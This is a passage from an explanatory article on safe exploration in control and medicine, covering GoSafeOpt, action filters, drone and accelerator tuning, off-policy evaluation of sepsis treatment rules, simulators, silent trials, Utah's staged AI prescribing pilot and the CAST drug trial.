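For example, suppose one controller kept a robot arm at least 10 cm from a wall. The clearance can change by at most 2 cm for each centimetre of difference in state, and the arm can move at most 1 cm between checks. The trial can then continue while the arm is within 4 cm of a recorded state, since 2 × (4 + 1) = 10. If the next check finds it 4.5 cm away, the backup takes over with a guaranteed clearance of at least 10 − 2 × 4.5 = 1 cm. Because the arm can never be more than 5 cm away at that check, the guaranteed clearance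 cannot fall below zero. (A real arm's state includes its speed as well as its position.)

If the trial finishes uninterrupted, the algorithm adds the setting to the safe set and restarts the first stage from there. An interrupted setting may still be safe, because the arm might have avoided the wall on a path unlike any it had followed before. The algorithm puts such settings aside and reconsiders them when it has more backups.

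The guarantee depends on SafeOpt's assumptions and several others. The measured state has to include everything that affects what happens next. A backup that worked with a cool motor may fail with a hot one if nobody measures the temperature. The engineer also has to know L and m. The method suits limits that apply at each moment, such as the distance to a wall, but not limits on a running total, such as the heat absorbed over a whole run. If the controller changes halfway through a run, the total could exceed the limit even if each part was acceptable.

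Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a robot arm that had to follow a path close to a wall. They adjusted three settings that control the arm's stiffness, starting from half the maximum allowed. The computer measured the arm's state 250 times a second and checked 100 times a second whether to switch to a backup. In three runs of 50 trials each, the arm never broke the safety limit, and at least once a backup steered it away from the wall. A version of SafeOpt designed for more parameters was equally safe but found worse settings.

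The true violation rate could still be as high as 2% after 150 trials without a violation, even if the trials were independent. Two of the best settings were at the top of the permitted range, so better ones may lie beyond it. Sukhija and colleagues could not establish that this task had separate safe regions, so GoSafeOpt may have done better only because it could jump ahead within one region that SafeOpt was crossing slowly.

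A simulated task did have a gap, and GoSafeOpt crossed it while SafeOpt stayed on the side where it started. About 4 of GoSafeOpt's 4,000 trials were unsafe. All of these happened in the ordinary search stage, so they came from wrong bounds, not from backups that took over too late. In a harder simulation, GoSafeOpt had no failures in 20 runs. Constrained Bayesian optimisation found equally good settings but made more than 15 unsafe trials on average. It would have been a reasonable choice for a machine that survives crashes.

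### Filters that replace dangerous actions

An action filter sits between a learning system and the machine's motors. It predicts the result of each proposed action and replaces any that would leave the machine unable to recover.

Suppose the test car's filter acts every tenth of a second. If the car holds its speed of 20 m/s, it covers 2 metres before the next decision and then needs 40 metres to stop, so the filter allows this only when the wall is at least 42 metres away. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s², it covers 2.01 metres, reaches 20.2 m/s and then needs 40.8 metres to stop, so the filter requires 42.8 metres. At 42.5 metres, the filter would block the acceleration but let the car hold its speed, and at 41 metres it would apply the brakes.

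This protects the car even at the start of training, when the learning system's choices may be almost random, because it does not depend on the system having learned anything about walls. But the filter has to predict far enough ahead. If it predicted only a tenth of a second ahead, then at 38 metres it would predict an undamaged car at 36 metres and let it continue. Berkenkamp and colleagues mention a method by Dalal and colleagues that uses a known model to ensure safety at the next time step. For the car, this would be enough only if the safety limit already included the stopping distance.

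The filter also depends on an accurate model of the brakes. On a wet road, they might slow the car by only 4 m/s every second. If the filter is still set for 5 and starts braking at 40 metres, the car will hit the wall at almost 9 m/s. A filter set for 4 would prevent this, but it would start braking at 50 metres in all weather, which makes it hard to learn to drive fast on a dry road. *Learning Autonomous Race Driving with Action Mapping Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that many safe learning methods need such prior knowledge of the dynamics and the limits. GoSafeOpt uses recorded runs instead of a full model of the machine, but it still needs an upper limit on how fast the safety margin can change.

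### Why a limit on average cost does not protect training

Constrained reinforcement learning usually looks for the decision rule with the highest reward among those whose average cost stays below a limit. Suppose each crash costs 1 and the limit is 0.01, or one crash per 100 runs. A common method subtracts a penalty of λ from the reward for each crash. It adjusts λ after every batch of runs, for example by

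λ ← max(0, λ + 10 × (observed crash rate − 0.01)).

If λ starts at zero, the only initial penalty for a crash is any reward the system loses by crashing. If 40 of the first 100 runs end in a crash, λ rises to 3.9. If none do, it stays at zero. The method therefore needs crashes to learn how heavily to penalise them. If the crash rate then fell steadily from 40% to 1% over 1,000 runs, there would be about 205 crashes before the system met the limit.

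Some methods try to meet the limit throughout training. Berkenkamp and colleagues cite constrained policy optimisation, by Achiam and colleagues, as an algorithm guaranteed to meet the constraint. But when the constraint applies to an average over runs, even a method that met it from the first run would permit about 100 crashes in 10,000 training runs. Those crashes do no harm in a simulator, but on a real machine the learning system would need a filter or a backup controller to prevent individual crashes.

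### Quadrotors

Berkenkamp and colleagues used SafeOpt to tune a quadrotor drone. Each evaluation was a five-second flight in which the drone had to move one metre sideways. The first test adjusted two controller settings, starting from a pair that was stable but performed poorly. The search range deliberately included values certain to cause a crash. The safety threshold was a minimum score, which penalised position errors and abrupt control actions. In 30 flights, the algorithm never tried settings that scored below the threshold, and it found a pair that made the drone respond quickly and smoothly.

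The second test used a different controller and judged both performance and safety by position error alone. This time the drone had a serious crash, and the researchers stopped the experiment. The search reduced the error by choosing increasingly aggressive settings, which also amplified the noise in the drone's measurements. The error kept falling until the drone crashed, when performance dropped abruptly. That abrupt drop violated the smoothness assumption, but the more basic mistake was to treat accurate flying as evidence of safe flying.

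The remedy was to add a second safety function, the drone's maximum rotation rate during the flight, with a limit of 0.5 radians per second. High rotation rates are a sign that a drone is oscillating. With this limit, the search stopped expanding before it broke either safety condition. The drone could hardly make the sideways move below 0.4 radians per second, so the limit left little margin above normal flight. A better statistical model could not have supplied this limit, because someone had to know to measure rotation.

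In another experiment, the drone flew in a circle with a radius of one metre. The researchers began at 1 metre per second and then repeatedly chose the highest speed for which they could certify at least one safe setting from the existing data. They reached 1.8 metres per second. Aggressive settings worked best at low speed but became unsafe at higher speeds, where the drone lagged behind its target and gentler settings did better.

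### Comparison with flight testing

Test pilots use a similar method to widen a new aircraft's flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which it may fly. They start well inside the range that engineers have calculated to be safe, then move outward in steps. At each step, engineers compare the measurements with their predictions before allowing the next.

One danger is flutter, a vibration in which the passing air feeds energy into a wing and can tear it off within seconds. To predict it, the crew shake the structure at each speed and measure the damping, or how quickly the vibration dies away. Suppose damping is 6% at 400 km/h, 5% at 450 and 4% at 500. A straight line through these results gives 3% at 550 and reaches zero, where flutter begins, at 700. Flutter may begin at a lower speed than this, because damping can fall more steeply just before it. The crew would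 therefore increase speed in smaller steps as the damping fell, and would stop if it fell faster than predicted.

SafeOpt's steps shrink near the limit too, but its certification rule does not respond to a worsening trend. Flight testers also have wind tunnel results, ground vibration tests and a physical model of the aircraft, and people review the evidence between steps. SafeOpt is for machines without such a model, whose operators may want to run dozens of trials in an afternoon without a review after each one.

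Recoverability matters in both cases. A pilot who notices weak damping can slow down, which usually takes the aircraft back to a condition it has already flown safely. Once flutter has started, there may be no time to slow down.

### Particle accelerators

Kirschner and colleagues tuned the proton accelerator by changing the currents in magnets that focus the beam. They wanted to reduce the number of particles lost from the beam, because these can damage equipment and make it radioactive. Any of 224 measured signals, mostly from loss monitors and sensors on the parts that trim the beam, could trigger a shutdown. Where a signal had a separate warning level, they used that level as the safety threshold so that a small violation would not stop the beam.

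A full search over 16 magnets would have been impractical, so their method searched along one line at a time. It took a few measurements near the best setting so far, estimated the direction of greatest improvement, and moved in that direction in steps of at most 10% of each magnet's range. A variant changed one magnet at a time. They compared both with Nelder–Mead and CMA-ES, two standard search methods with no safety rule.

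| Test | Method | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Low power, 5 magnets | Nelder–Mead | Exceeded limits at steps 2 to 4, shutdown at step 12 |
| Low power, 5 magnets | Bayesian optimisation without a safety rule | Shutdown at step 19 |
| Low power, 5 magnets | CMA-ES | Exceeded a limit at step 12, no shutdown |
| Low power, 5 magnets | Safe methods, with a 10% margin | No shutdown |
| Full power, 16 magnets | CMA-ES | Shutdown ended the run after 50 steps |
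| Full power, 16 magnets | Safe method changing one magnet at a time, no margin | Shutdown ended the run after 110 steps |
| Full power, 16 magnets | Safe method choosing its own direction, no margin | Two complete runs, no shutdown |

The safe methods did better overall, but one of them still caused a shutdown at full power, where a mistake matters most. Kirschner and colleagues suggest two explanations. The full-power test used an early version that combined all 224 signals into one safety function, equal to whichever signal was closest to its limit. That function has a sharp corner wherever a different signal becomes the closest, and a smooth model fits such corners badly. The test also had no safety margin, so noise alone could push a signal over its limit when its average was just below. They recommend the more cautious version they used at low power, but report no test of it at full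 power, so it remains uncertain how well the margin works there.

Limiting the size of each step also saved time, because the accelerator's control systems took longer to settle after a large change, which delayed the next reading. At low power, a safe method without the limit took about one and a half times as long to finish. In dose escalation, by contrast, small steps delay useful treatment.

During the search, the operators could see a plot of the machine settings that the model predicted were safe. If the safe region looked implausibly wide, they could choose more cautious model settings. This check is useful when operators know the machine well, but it made the experiment's safety depend partly on their judgement.

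### Current practice

Wischnewski and colleagues' race car study, *A Model-Free Algorithm to Safely Approach the Handling Limit of an Autonomous Racecar* (2019), also had an overconfident model. It used bounds of two standard deviations and a kernel that lets performance change over short distances, which is normally a cautious choice, but Stenger and colleagues report that wrong model settings led to safety violations. Many later studies fixed their model settings in advance instead of estimating them from the data during the search. This prevents a few lucky results from making the model overconfident, but the engineer needs good settings to start with.

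Stenger and colleagues' September 2026 review covers 110 studies that used Bayesian optimisation to tune controllers on real hardware. Some studies belong to more than one of the groups below.

| Type of search | Studies |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayesian optimisation | 57 |
| Safe exploration | 16 |
| Constraints learned during the search, with violations allowed | 10 |
| Crashes recorded as failed trials | 5 |

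About half of the studies used no special method, for safety or any other purpose. These searches may still have been safe if the engineers chose a harmless range of settings or stood by with an emergency stop. Most searches adjusted fewer than ten parameters, which makes it easier to choose such a range by hand. The counts do not show which approach causes fewer accidents, and researchers are more likely to publish a successful search than one that damaged the machine.

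Six of the 16 safe-exploration studies used laboratory demonstrators such as pendulums and small drones, and five involved industrial or process systems. None of the 16 was among the review's 17 medical studies, even though the medical studies tuned devices such as exoskeletons and artificial legs while people were using them. Hardware tests of the safe methods have therefore mostly involved machines that could be repaired if they were damaged.

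*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Castell Blasco and Bouton, 2026), from the telecoms company Ericsson, applies safe search to mobile phone antennas, where a single trial can take up to a day. Tilting an antenna may give most users a faster connection but leave others without a signal, so the safety function counts the users whose signal is acceptable. The paper tests the method only in simulation.

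Their method starts with ten data points from another antenna, chosen because the two responded similarly when engineers adjusted a different setting, beam width. In one example, the borrowed data gave the search three separate safe regions, so it could reach settings on the far side of a gap without a backup controller. This is risky because the method judges similarity by correlation, which measures whether results rise and fall together but not whether they are at the same level. For example, three tilts might give 100, 90 and 80 users an acceptable signal from one antenna, and 70, 60 and 50 from another. The correlation is perfect, but if the safety threshold is 75 users, all three tilts are safe for the first antenna and none is safe for the second.

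## Evidence gathered before and during the first live use

Ericsson's method uses results from one antenna to decide which settings are safe to try on another. Hospitals have a much richer source of such evidence in their records, which show what happened to many thousands of patients under treatments their doctors chose. Off-policy evaluation uses these records to estimate how a new decision rule would perform, without using it to treat anyone.

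Sepsis, in which the body damages its own organs in responding to an infection, has become the standard test case. Doctors maintain circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels to raise blood pressure. They reconsider the doses every few hours, but may not know for days whether the patient will survive.

### Reweighting past decisions

Importance weighting looks for patients who happened to get the treatments that the new rule would have chosen, and counts them more heavily to make up for those who did not. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the formula. Patient n gets the weight

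wₙ = ∏ₜ q(aₜ | sₜ) / p(aₜ | sₜ),

and the estimated value of the new rule is

V = (1/N) Σₙ wₙRₙ.

Here aₜ is the treatment the patient received at decision t, and sₜ is the patient's recorded condition at that point. p is the doctors' probability of giving that treatment, q is the new rule's probability of giving it, and ∏ multiplies the ratios for all the decisions together. Rₙ is the outcome's score, for example 1 for survival and 0 for death.

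Suppose doctors gave a drug to 20% of patients in a certain condition, and the new rule would give it to all of them. Each patient who got the drug has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and represents five patients. Those who did not get it have a weight of zero.

The method works only if doctors sometimes chose what the new rule would choose. If they never gave a drug to patients in a particular condition, the records can't show how such patients respond to it. Gottesman and colleagues found that rules an algorithm learned from such records tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest sepsis patients. Almost all of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment, which doctors had hardly ever tried, above aggressive treatment.

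Records also run out quickly when treatment involves a series of decisions. Suppose a new rule agrees with clinicians half the time at each of five independent decisions. The share of patients whose treatment followed the rule throughout is

0.5⁵ = 1/32,

or about 31 of 1,000. If 25 of those 31 survived, the estimated survival rate is 81%, but the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 93%. In the sepsis records that Gottesman and colleagues used, 79% of patients survived under their doctors' own decisions, so a result like this could not show whether the new rule was better or worse.

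Those records contained 13 decisions per patient on average, and up to 20.

| Agreement at each decision | Matching records per 1,000, five decisions | 13 decisions | 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |
| 70% | 168 | 10 | 1 |
| 90% | 590 | 254 | 122 |

Real decisions are not independent, so the true numbers may be higher. But the pattern is discouraging for anyone hoping to find a much better treatment in old records, because the more a rule departs from current practice, the less evidence the records contain about it.

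Weighted importance sampling steadies the estimates by rescaling the weights so that a few huge ones cannot push the result outside the possible range. Doubly robust methods steady them by adding a model that predicts outcomes. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) explains that these methods still depend on the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients who would give as precise an estimate. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) found that 44,894 patients from a larger Korean stroke registry gave an effective sample size of about 94, or 0.21%.

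The choice of evaluation method can also determine which rule appears better. Gottesman and colleagues scored survival as +100 and death as −100, with later outcomes counting for less. The doctors' decisions scored about 30, and a rule that saved everyone would have scored about 50 if patients stayed as long as before. An estimate from a model built from the records put the learned rule's score as high as 70, which would mean no deaths and much shorter stays. A doubly robust estimate also put the learned rule ahead of the doctors, but its lead disappeared under a weighted method that did not use the model.

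### Hidden confounding

A confounder is something that influences both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome. Suppose a drug cuts deaths by a fifth in every kind of patient. Doctors give it to 80% of the patients who look frail at the bedside and to 20% of those who look robust. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 patients.

| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
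|---|---|---|
| Frail | 160 of 400 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Robust | 8 of 100 (8%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| All | 168 of 500 (34%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |

If nobody recorded which patients looked frail, the analyst has only the last row, in which the drug seems to nearly double the death rate. Importance weighting does not correct this. Half of all patients got the drug, so every patient has a weight of 2 and the estimates remain 34% with the drug and 18% without it. If the records include frailty, each robust patient who got the drug has a weight of 5 and each frail one a weight of 1.25. The estimates are then 24% with the drug and 30% without it, which are the true rates.

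If the records omit a confounder, a larger database makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can confirm that the records contain every confounder. Someone who knows the disease has to judge whether anything important is missing.

Rhee's stroke study suggests that even recorded severity can mislead. It compared a learned rule for choosing blood-thinning treatment with the doctors' own choices, scoring patients by their disability three months later. The learned rule led by 0.0069 on a standard score and by 0.0101 when the score also penalised early deterioration. The odds of a result as strong as the second occurring by chance appeared to be about 1 in 5,000. The second result also passed a common test of how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain it.

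About 70% of the variation in disability was predictable from the patients' condition before treatment, so a small error in adjusting for severity could easily look like a treatment effect. When Rhee removed the predictable part from both components of the score, the lead shrank from 0.0101 to 0.0025, well within the range of chance. The adjustment may also have removed some real benefit, at most about 27% by Rhee's estimate. That loss alone would have reduced the lead only to about 0.0074, so it cannot explain most of the fall.

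### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn treatment from patient records is the AI Clinician, published in 2018. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) describes how the system used reinforcement learning on intensive care data to recommend sepsis treatment. Weighted importance sampling suggested that more patients would survive under its recommendations. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) cites an estimate that systems of this kind could cut mortality from around 13% to around 5%.

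There were reasons from the start to doubt this estimate, though such a large benefit would justify urgent trials if the estimate were reliable. Three of the AI Clinician's developers had co-written a 2018 warning about this kind of evidence with Gottesman and colleagues. In one test, they sorted patients into 100 groups by similarity and learned a treatment for each group. When they repeated the sorting from different random starting points, with the same records and algorithm, the new rules agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices, so at least some of the rules must have been far from the best.

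Rhee adds that the 2018 paper did not check its result with fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate model to predict how patients would fare under the finished rule. In the stroke data, estimates directly from the learning algorithm were 5 to 131 times as large as those from this check. The AI Clinician may also work less well outside intensive care. The 2025 review *Beyond Prediction* describes a study that applied it to emergency departments, where fewer than 1% of patients had complete data by the sixth hour.

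A newer sepsis system shows how a good overall estimate can hide a weakness. The system finds the 100 most similar cases in the records, groups them by treatment, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested it on 6,928 patients whose records it had not learned from. Their score combines survival with changes in the severity of illness.

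| Patients | System's score minus doctors' score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +2.97 | 1.22 to 4.61 |
| Severely ill | +2.37 | −1.28 to 5.37 |
| Plausible treatments differ widely | −1.43 | −4.21 to 1.83 |
| Abnormal results in at least five body systems | −2.98 | −6.24 to 1.38 |

The system may have been no worse than the doctors in the last two groups, since both intervals include zero. But it did significantly worse there than with other patients, and these are the cases in which doctors most need help. The way it estimates death rates may be part of the reason. If doctors had spread 100 similar patients over eight treatments, each treatment's death rate would be based on about 12 people, and one extra death would change it by 8 percentage points.

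Sivaraman and colleagues then ran a randomised experiment with 228 critical care physicians, who chose treatments for complex cases described in writing. Five experts had rated every possible choice. Unaided physicians picked one of the best-rated treatments 47.1% of the time. Physicians who saw the system's single recommendation did so 56.3% of the time, although always following it would have led them to a best-rated treatment only 31.8% of the time. When the recommendation was poor, many physicians chose a treatment that was close to it but better. A list of treatments to avoid was less useful, and physicians who saw it picked a best-rated treatment 42.9% of the time.

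None of these scores differed from the unaided score by more than chance could explain, and the experiment measured agreement with experts instead of survival. Still, it exposed a gap in the usual evidence from records, which is based on the assumption that doctors either follow every recommendation or are not involved at all.

New systems still rely on that evidence. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (November 2026) reports that a treatment rule built on a language model scored 0.214 above clinicians, with a 95% interval of 0.091 to 0.300. The rule did better under two methods of off-policy evaluation. This makes a fault in either method less likely, but both used the same patients' records, so a confounder missing from the records could have biased both results.

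### Simulated patients

A simulator can test treatments that no doctor has tried, because it calculates the outcome from equations. The best-known medical example models type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin and blood glucose rises dangerously without injections. In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration accepted this simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padova, in place of animal tests for automatic insulin controllers, though developers still had to run trials on people afterwards.

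The simulator contains 300 virtual adults, adolescents and children. Its equations describe how glucose from a meal and injected insulin enter the blood, and how the body's tissues respond. Each virtual patient has different values in these equations, to reproduce the variation between real people. The controller receives simulated sensor readings and calculates how much insulin to give. If it sends a virtual child's glucose too low, the developers can correct the fault before any real child uses the controller.

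But a simulator cannot reveal a danger that its equations leave out. Suppose one unit of insulin normally lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL. At a reading of 250 with a target of 110, the controller gives

(250 − 110) / 50 = 2.8 units.

After hard exercise, one unit might lower glucose by 80 mg/dL instead. The same dose would then take the patient down to 26, far below the 54 that doctors treat as dangerous. If the equations ignore exercise, all 300 virtual patients could come through the test safely. Similarly, the macaques in the TGN1412 tests could not have a reaction that depended on human cells.

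Developers can add a danger to a simulator once they know about it. Early versions of the diabetes simulator kept each patient's response to insulin constant through the day, and later ones let it vary. Developers can also test the effects of a blocked insulin tube or a forgotten meal. But they cannot count the dangers nobody has thought of, so success with 300 virtual patients is not equivalent to success with 300 real ones. Sepsis is even harder to simulate, because doctors know much less about how a particular patient will respond to treatment.

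### Comparing a new treatment with the care a patient would have had

Records can also help during a live search, by providing a basis for estimating how each patient would have fared under standard care. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, from July 2026, uses them to define safety relative to that care. A cancer drug might count as unsafe if it left a patient's quality of life much worse than the usual drug would have. This is hard to judge because a patient who takes the new drug has no observed result for the usual one, and that missing result is called a counterfactual.

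The method splits past records of standard care into two parts. It uses the first to train a model that predicts a patient's outcome. It then applies the model to the second part and measures how far the real outcomes exceeded the predictions. From these errors it sets an upper limit, U, that a new patient's outcome under standard care should exceed only with a small probability ε. A trial counts as safe if

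Y − U + ω ≥ 0,

where Y is the outcome with the new treatment and ω is the shortfall that the investigators will tolerate.

Suppose a model predicts that the standard drug would lower a patient's blood pressure by 12 points, and 99% of past patients did no more than 9 points better than predicted. U is then 12 + 9 = 21. If the new drug lowers the pressure by 16 points and the tolerance is 3, the result is 16 − 21 + 3 = −2, and the trial counts as a failure. The new drug probably worked better than the standard one would have, but the method cannot establish that with enough confidence for this patient. With ε at 1%, the method also needs at least 99 records in the second part to set a finite limit.

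The rest of the method works like the failure-rate method that becomes more cautious after each failure. It has to reserve part of the allowance for cases in which U was too low. If the total allowance is α, the rate of failures it can permit itself is

α′ = (α − ε) / (1 − ε).

With α at 5% and ε at 1%, that leaves about 4%. If the safety condition involves four such estimates, only about 1% remains.

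The guarantee holds only if past patients resemble new ones or the investigators know how to reweight the records. For example, if the records come from one hospital and the search takes place at another with older patients, the investigators can give more weight to the records of older patients. But reweighting can't account for patients over 80 if the first hospital treated none. When the researchers changed the simulated population early in a search without adjusting the weights, the limits became unreliable.

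The paper's tests used a simulated chemical reaction, film ratings and artificial data. The method kept failures within the allowed limit, and most of the trials it counted as failures were actually acceptable. When the tolerance was small, it often defaulted to the standard option. None of the tests involved patients, and the paper warns that controlling the failure rate is not enough for most medical uses. The calculation needs the patient's result, so it detects a bad treatment only after the patient has had it.

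### Silent running

In silent running, a system receives live data from real patients and records what it would recommend, but the staff treating them do not see the recommendations. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* describes a plan to run the AI Clinician in four intensive care units, mainly to find out whether the software worked reliably in real time. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's page of the same title, researchers would compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions, and would show them to clinicians only in a second stage.

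Silent running can expose faults that do not show up in tidy historical data. A blood result that a researcher sees beside the 8 a.m. readings may not have reached the ward until noon. A system that needs complete data by the sixth hour would have failed almost immediately in the emergency departments described above. Silent running can also reveal an absurd dose before a doctor might prescribe it.

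A silent trial is much better at testing predictions than treatments. *COMPOSER-LLM* describes a silent trial of a system that detects sepsis from live, sometimes incomplete, clinical notes. Researchers can later check whether the patients it flagged had sepsis. But if the AI Clinician recommends twice the fluid that the doctor gives, researchers can't observe what the larger dose would have done. They can only compare outcomes between patients whose doctors happened to choose different doses, which brings back the problems of matching and confounding.

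Doctors' opinions fill part of this gap. In a planned follow-up at two London hospital trusts, researchers would ask clinicians whether each recommended dose seemed too high or too low. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study* also lists a question about whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give the dose automatically. Their answers should identify recommendations that look dangerous, but doctors may also reject a good dose because it is unfamiliar. In February 2026, more than seven years after the original paper, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* listed the study as not yet enrolling.

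Some groups add a rehearsal before the clinical stage. The University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2026) describes researchers working with Swedish intensive care staff to test models and screen designs in hospital simulation rooms. A rehearsal can show that staff misread a display, which silent running cannot do because nobody sees the display.

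### Staged authority

To learn what a system's decisions do, people eventually have to let it affect a real patient's treatment. Staged authority gives the system more independence only after it has done well under closer supervision, much as doctors raise a dose only after earlier patients have tolerated a lower one.

Utah began a pilot of this kind on 5 October 2026. An app from Nolla Health examines photographs of a patient's face, asks about medical history, and prescribes treatment for mild to moderate acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the app can choose from only eight medicines, all applied to the skin.

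| Stage | Patients | Physicians' role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Approve each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 400 | Review prescriptions weekly, after the app has issued them |
| 3 | All later patients | Review a sample of at least 10% each month |

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the rules for moving between stages. Before doctors stop approving prescriptions in advance, they must have agreed with the system in at least 95% of cases. The system must also never have missed a hard stop, a condition such as pregnancy or severe acne that requires it to refuse or refer the patient. The office describes this record as covering "hundreds of cases", which is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients. After a severe adverse event at any stage, the company must report it within 24 hours, and doctors resume reviewing every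 prescription.

John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told the *Los Angeles Times* that he doubted AI tools could meet the standard required to practise medicine alone. The pilot best addresses that concern by covering only a short list of medicines. Their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so most mistakes will do little harm, and patients can stop using a cream. The pilot excludes isotretinoin, a much riskier oral acne drug.

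### What 100 uneventful cases show

Suppose the first 100 patients have no serious adverse events. If the true risk per patient is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The upper 95% limit is the risk at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

If none of 100 patients has a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. For larger numbers of patients, dividing 3 by the number of patients closely approximates this upper limit.

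| Cases without a serious event | Upper 95% limit on the risk |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 400 | 0.75% |
| 500 | 0.60% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

A 3% risk of serious harm would be unacceptable for an acne cream. The real risk is surely far lower, but the evidence for that comes from long experience with the medicines, not from the first 100 patients.

Those patients also test the system and its supervisors together. If the app prescribed an unsuitable cream and a doctor stopped it, the patient would be unharmed and the count of serious events would stay at zero. Only the 400 patients in the second stage show what happens when the app's prescriptions go out unchecked. Even if none of them has a serious event, the limit is 0.75% instead of the 0.60% that would be calculated from all 500 patients.

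The doctors' corrections in the first stage are more informative. If they agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the 95% interval for the true rate of agreement runs from about 89% to 98%. The company's chief medical adviser told KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that it had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch, and NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports more than 96% agreement with doctors in internal tests. At 96%, about 16 of the 400 prescriptions in the second stage would differ from a doctor's choice. Most of these differences would probably be a matter of taste, so their nature matters more than the percentage.

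Doctors' disagreements with one another also limit how often a system can agree with them. Clinicians agreed with Doctronic, an earlier system that renews existing prescriptions, as often as they agreed with one another, according to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. The result is reassuring, but it cannot show whether the system and the doctors make the same mistakes.

Monthly samples are weak protection against rare errors. Suppose the acne app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and five of them are seriously wrong. A random 10% sample has only a 41% chance of including at least one of the five, and over three months the chance rises to 79%. The pilot also lets patients consult a doctor at any hour and requires physicians to review every reported adverse event, but a mistake that causes no obvious symptoms could still go unnoticed for months.

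Doctronic's first results show how slowly this kind of evidence accumulates. After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But practitioners were still authorising every renewal, and the office had no robust evidence of benefit.

The state later tightened the condition for Doctronic's second stage. Originally, the system could advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines needs 250 of its own, as well as the office's approval. If the original 250 had been spread evenly over ten groups, a clean record over the 25 cases in each group would have left an upper limit of 11% on that group's risk. A clean record over 250 cases lowers the limit to 1.2%.

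## When an unverified option may be tried

Utah requires 250 supervised renewals for each group of medicines, and someone has to be the first patient. On a strict view, nobody should be that patient if an acceptable alternative exists. The argument for this view has three premises:

1. Exposing someone to an avoidable unknown risk wrongs that person.
2. An unverified option carries an unknown risk.
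3. A known acceptable option exists, so the risk is avoidable.

It follows that nobody may try the unverified option, and anyone who disagrees has to reject a premise.

An unverified option carries an unknown risk almost by definition, but that risk may be small, as with a new mixture of two mild skin creams. Familiar options carry some unknown risk too, because an electrical current that a patient tolerated last month might hurt today. If any doubt were enough to rule out an option, it would also rule out standard care. Anyone who rejects unverified options because of their unknown risk therefore has to say how much doubt is too much, and reasonable people will set that limit differently.

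### CAST and the safety of accepted treatments

The claim that a known acceptable option exists often rests only on habit. In the 1980s, doctors commonly prescribed heart-rhythm drugs to heart attack survivors who still had extra heartbeats. The extra beats were associated with a higher risk of sudden death, and the drugs suppressed them. According to Wiki Journal Club, earlier studies were too small to show whether the drugs saved lives.

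The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began comparing three of these drugs with a placebo in June 1987. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* describes how doctors first gave patients a drug openly, then randomised those who responded. So by the doctors' measure, the treatment was working in everyone who entered the comparison.

In April 1989, the investigators withdrew two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them were dying. Journal Watch reports that after an average of ten months, the final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%), or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The investigators continued testing the third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped early for the same reason.

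No doctor could have discovered in a clinic that the drugs increased deaths. Among 20 such patients, a doctor would expect one or two deaths in ten months with the drugs and one or none without them. Each patient's heart tracing would also have shown the drug working as intended.

About 36 more of the placebo patients in CAST would have died if they had taken the drugs. Yet before the trial, someone who accepted the strict argument would probably have seen the drugs as the known acceptable option and the placebo as the gamble. The trial exposed 755 people to a deadly treatment, but many of them would probably have received it from their own doctors anyway, and nobody would have counted the deaths.

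A defender of the argument can reply that "known" should mean tested, and that these drugs were unverified options all along. The drugs are then no longer counterexamples to the premise, but the premise holds much less often. It holds most reliably in engineering, where a reactor may have run at one temperature for thousands of hours under constant measurement. In medicine, long use provides much weaker evidence, especially when the harm a drug causes looks like the disease it treats.

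### Consent

Perhaps an investigator does no wrong by exposing a patient to an unknown risk if the patient agrees, just as a surgeon does no wrong by cutting open a willing patient. The philosopher Arthur Schafer extended this idea to cases where the doctor prefers one treatment. The patient may weigh the side effects differently and consider the treatments about equally good, so on his view the doctor may offer a trial and let the patient decide.

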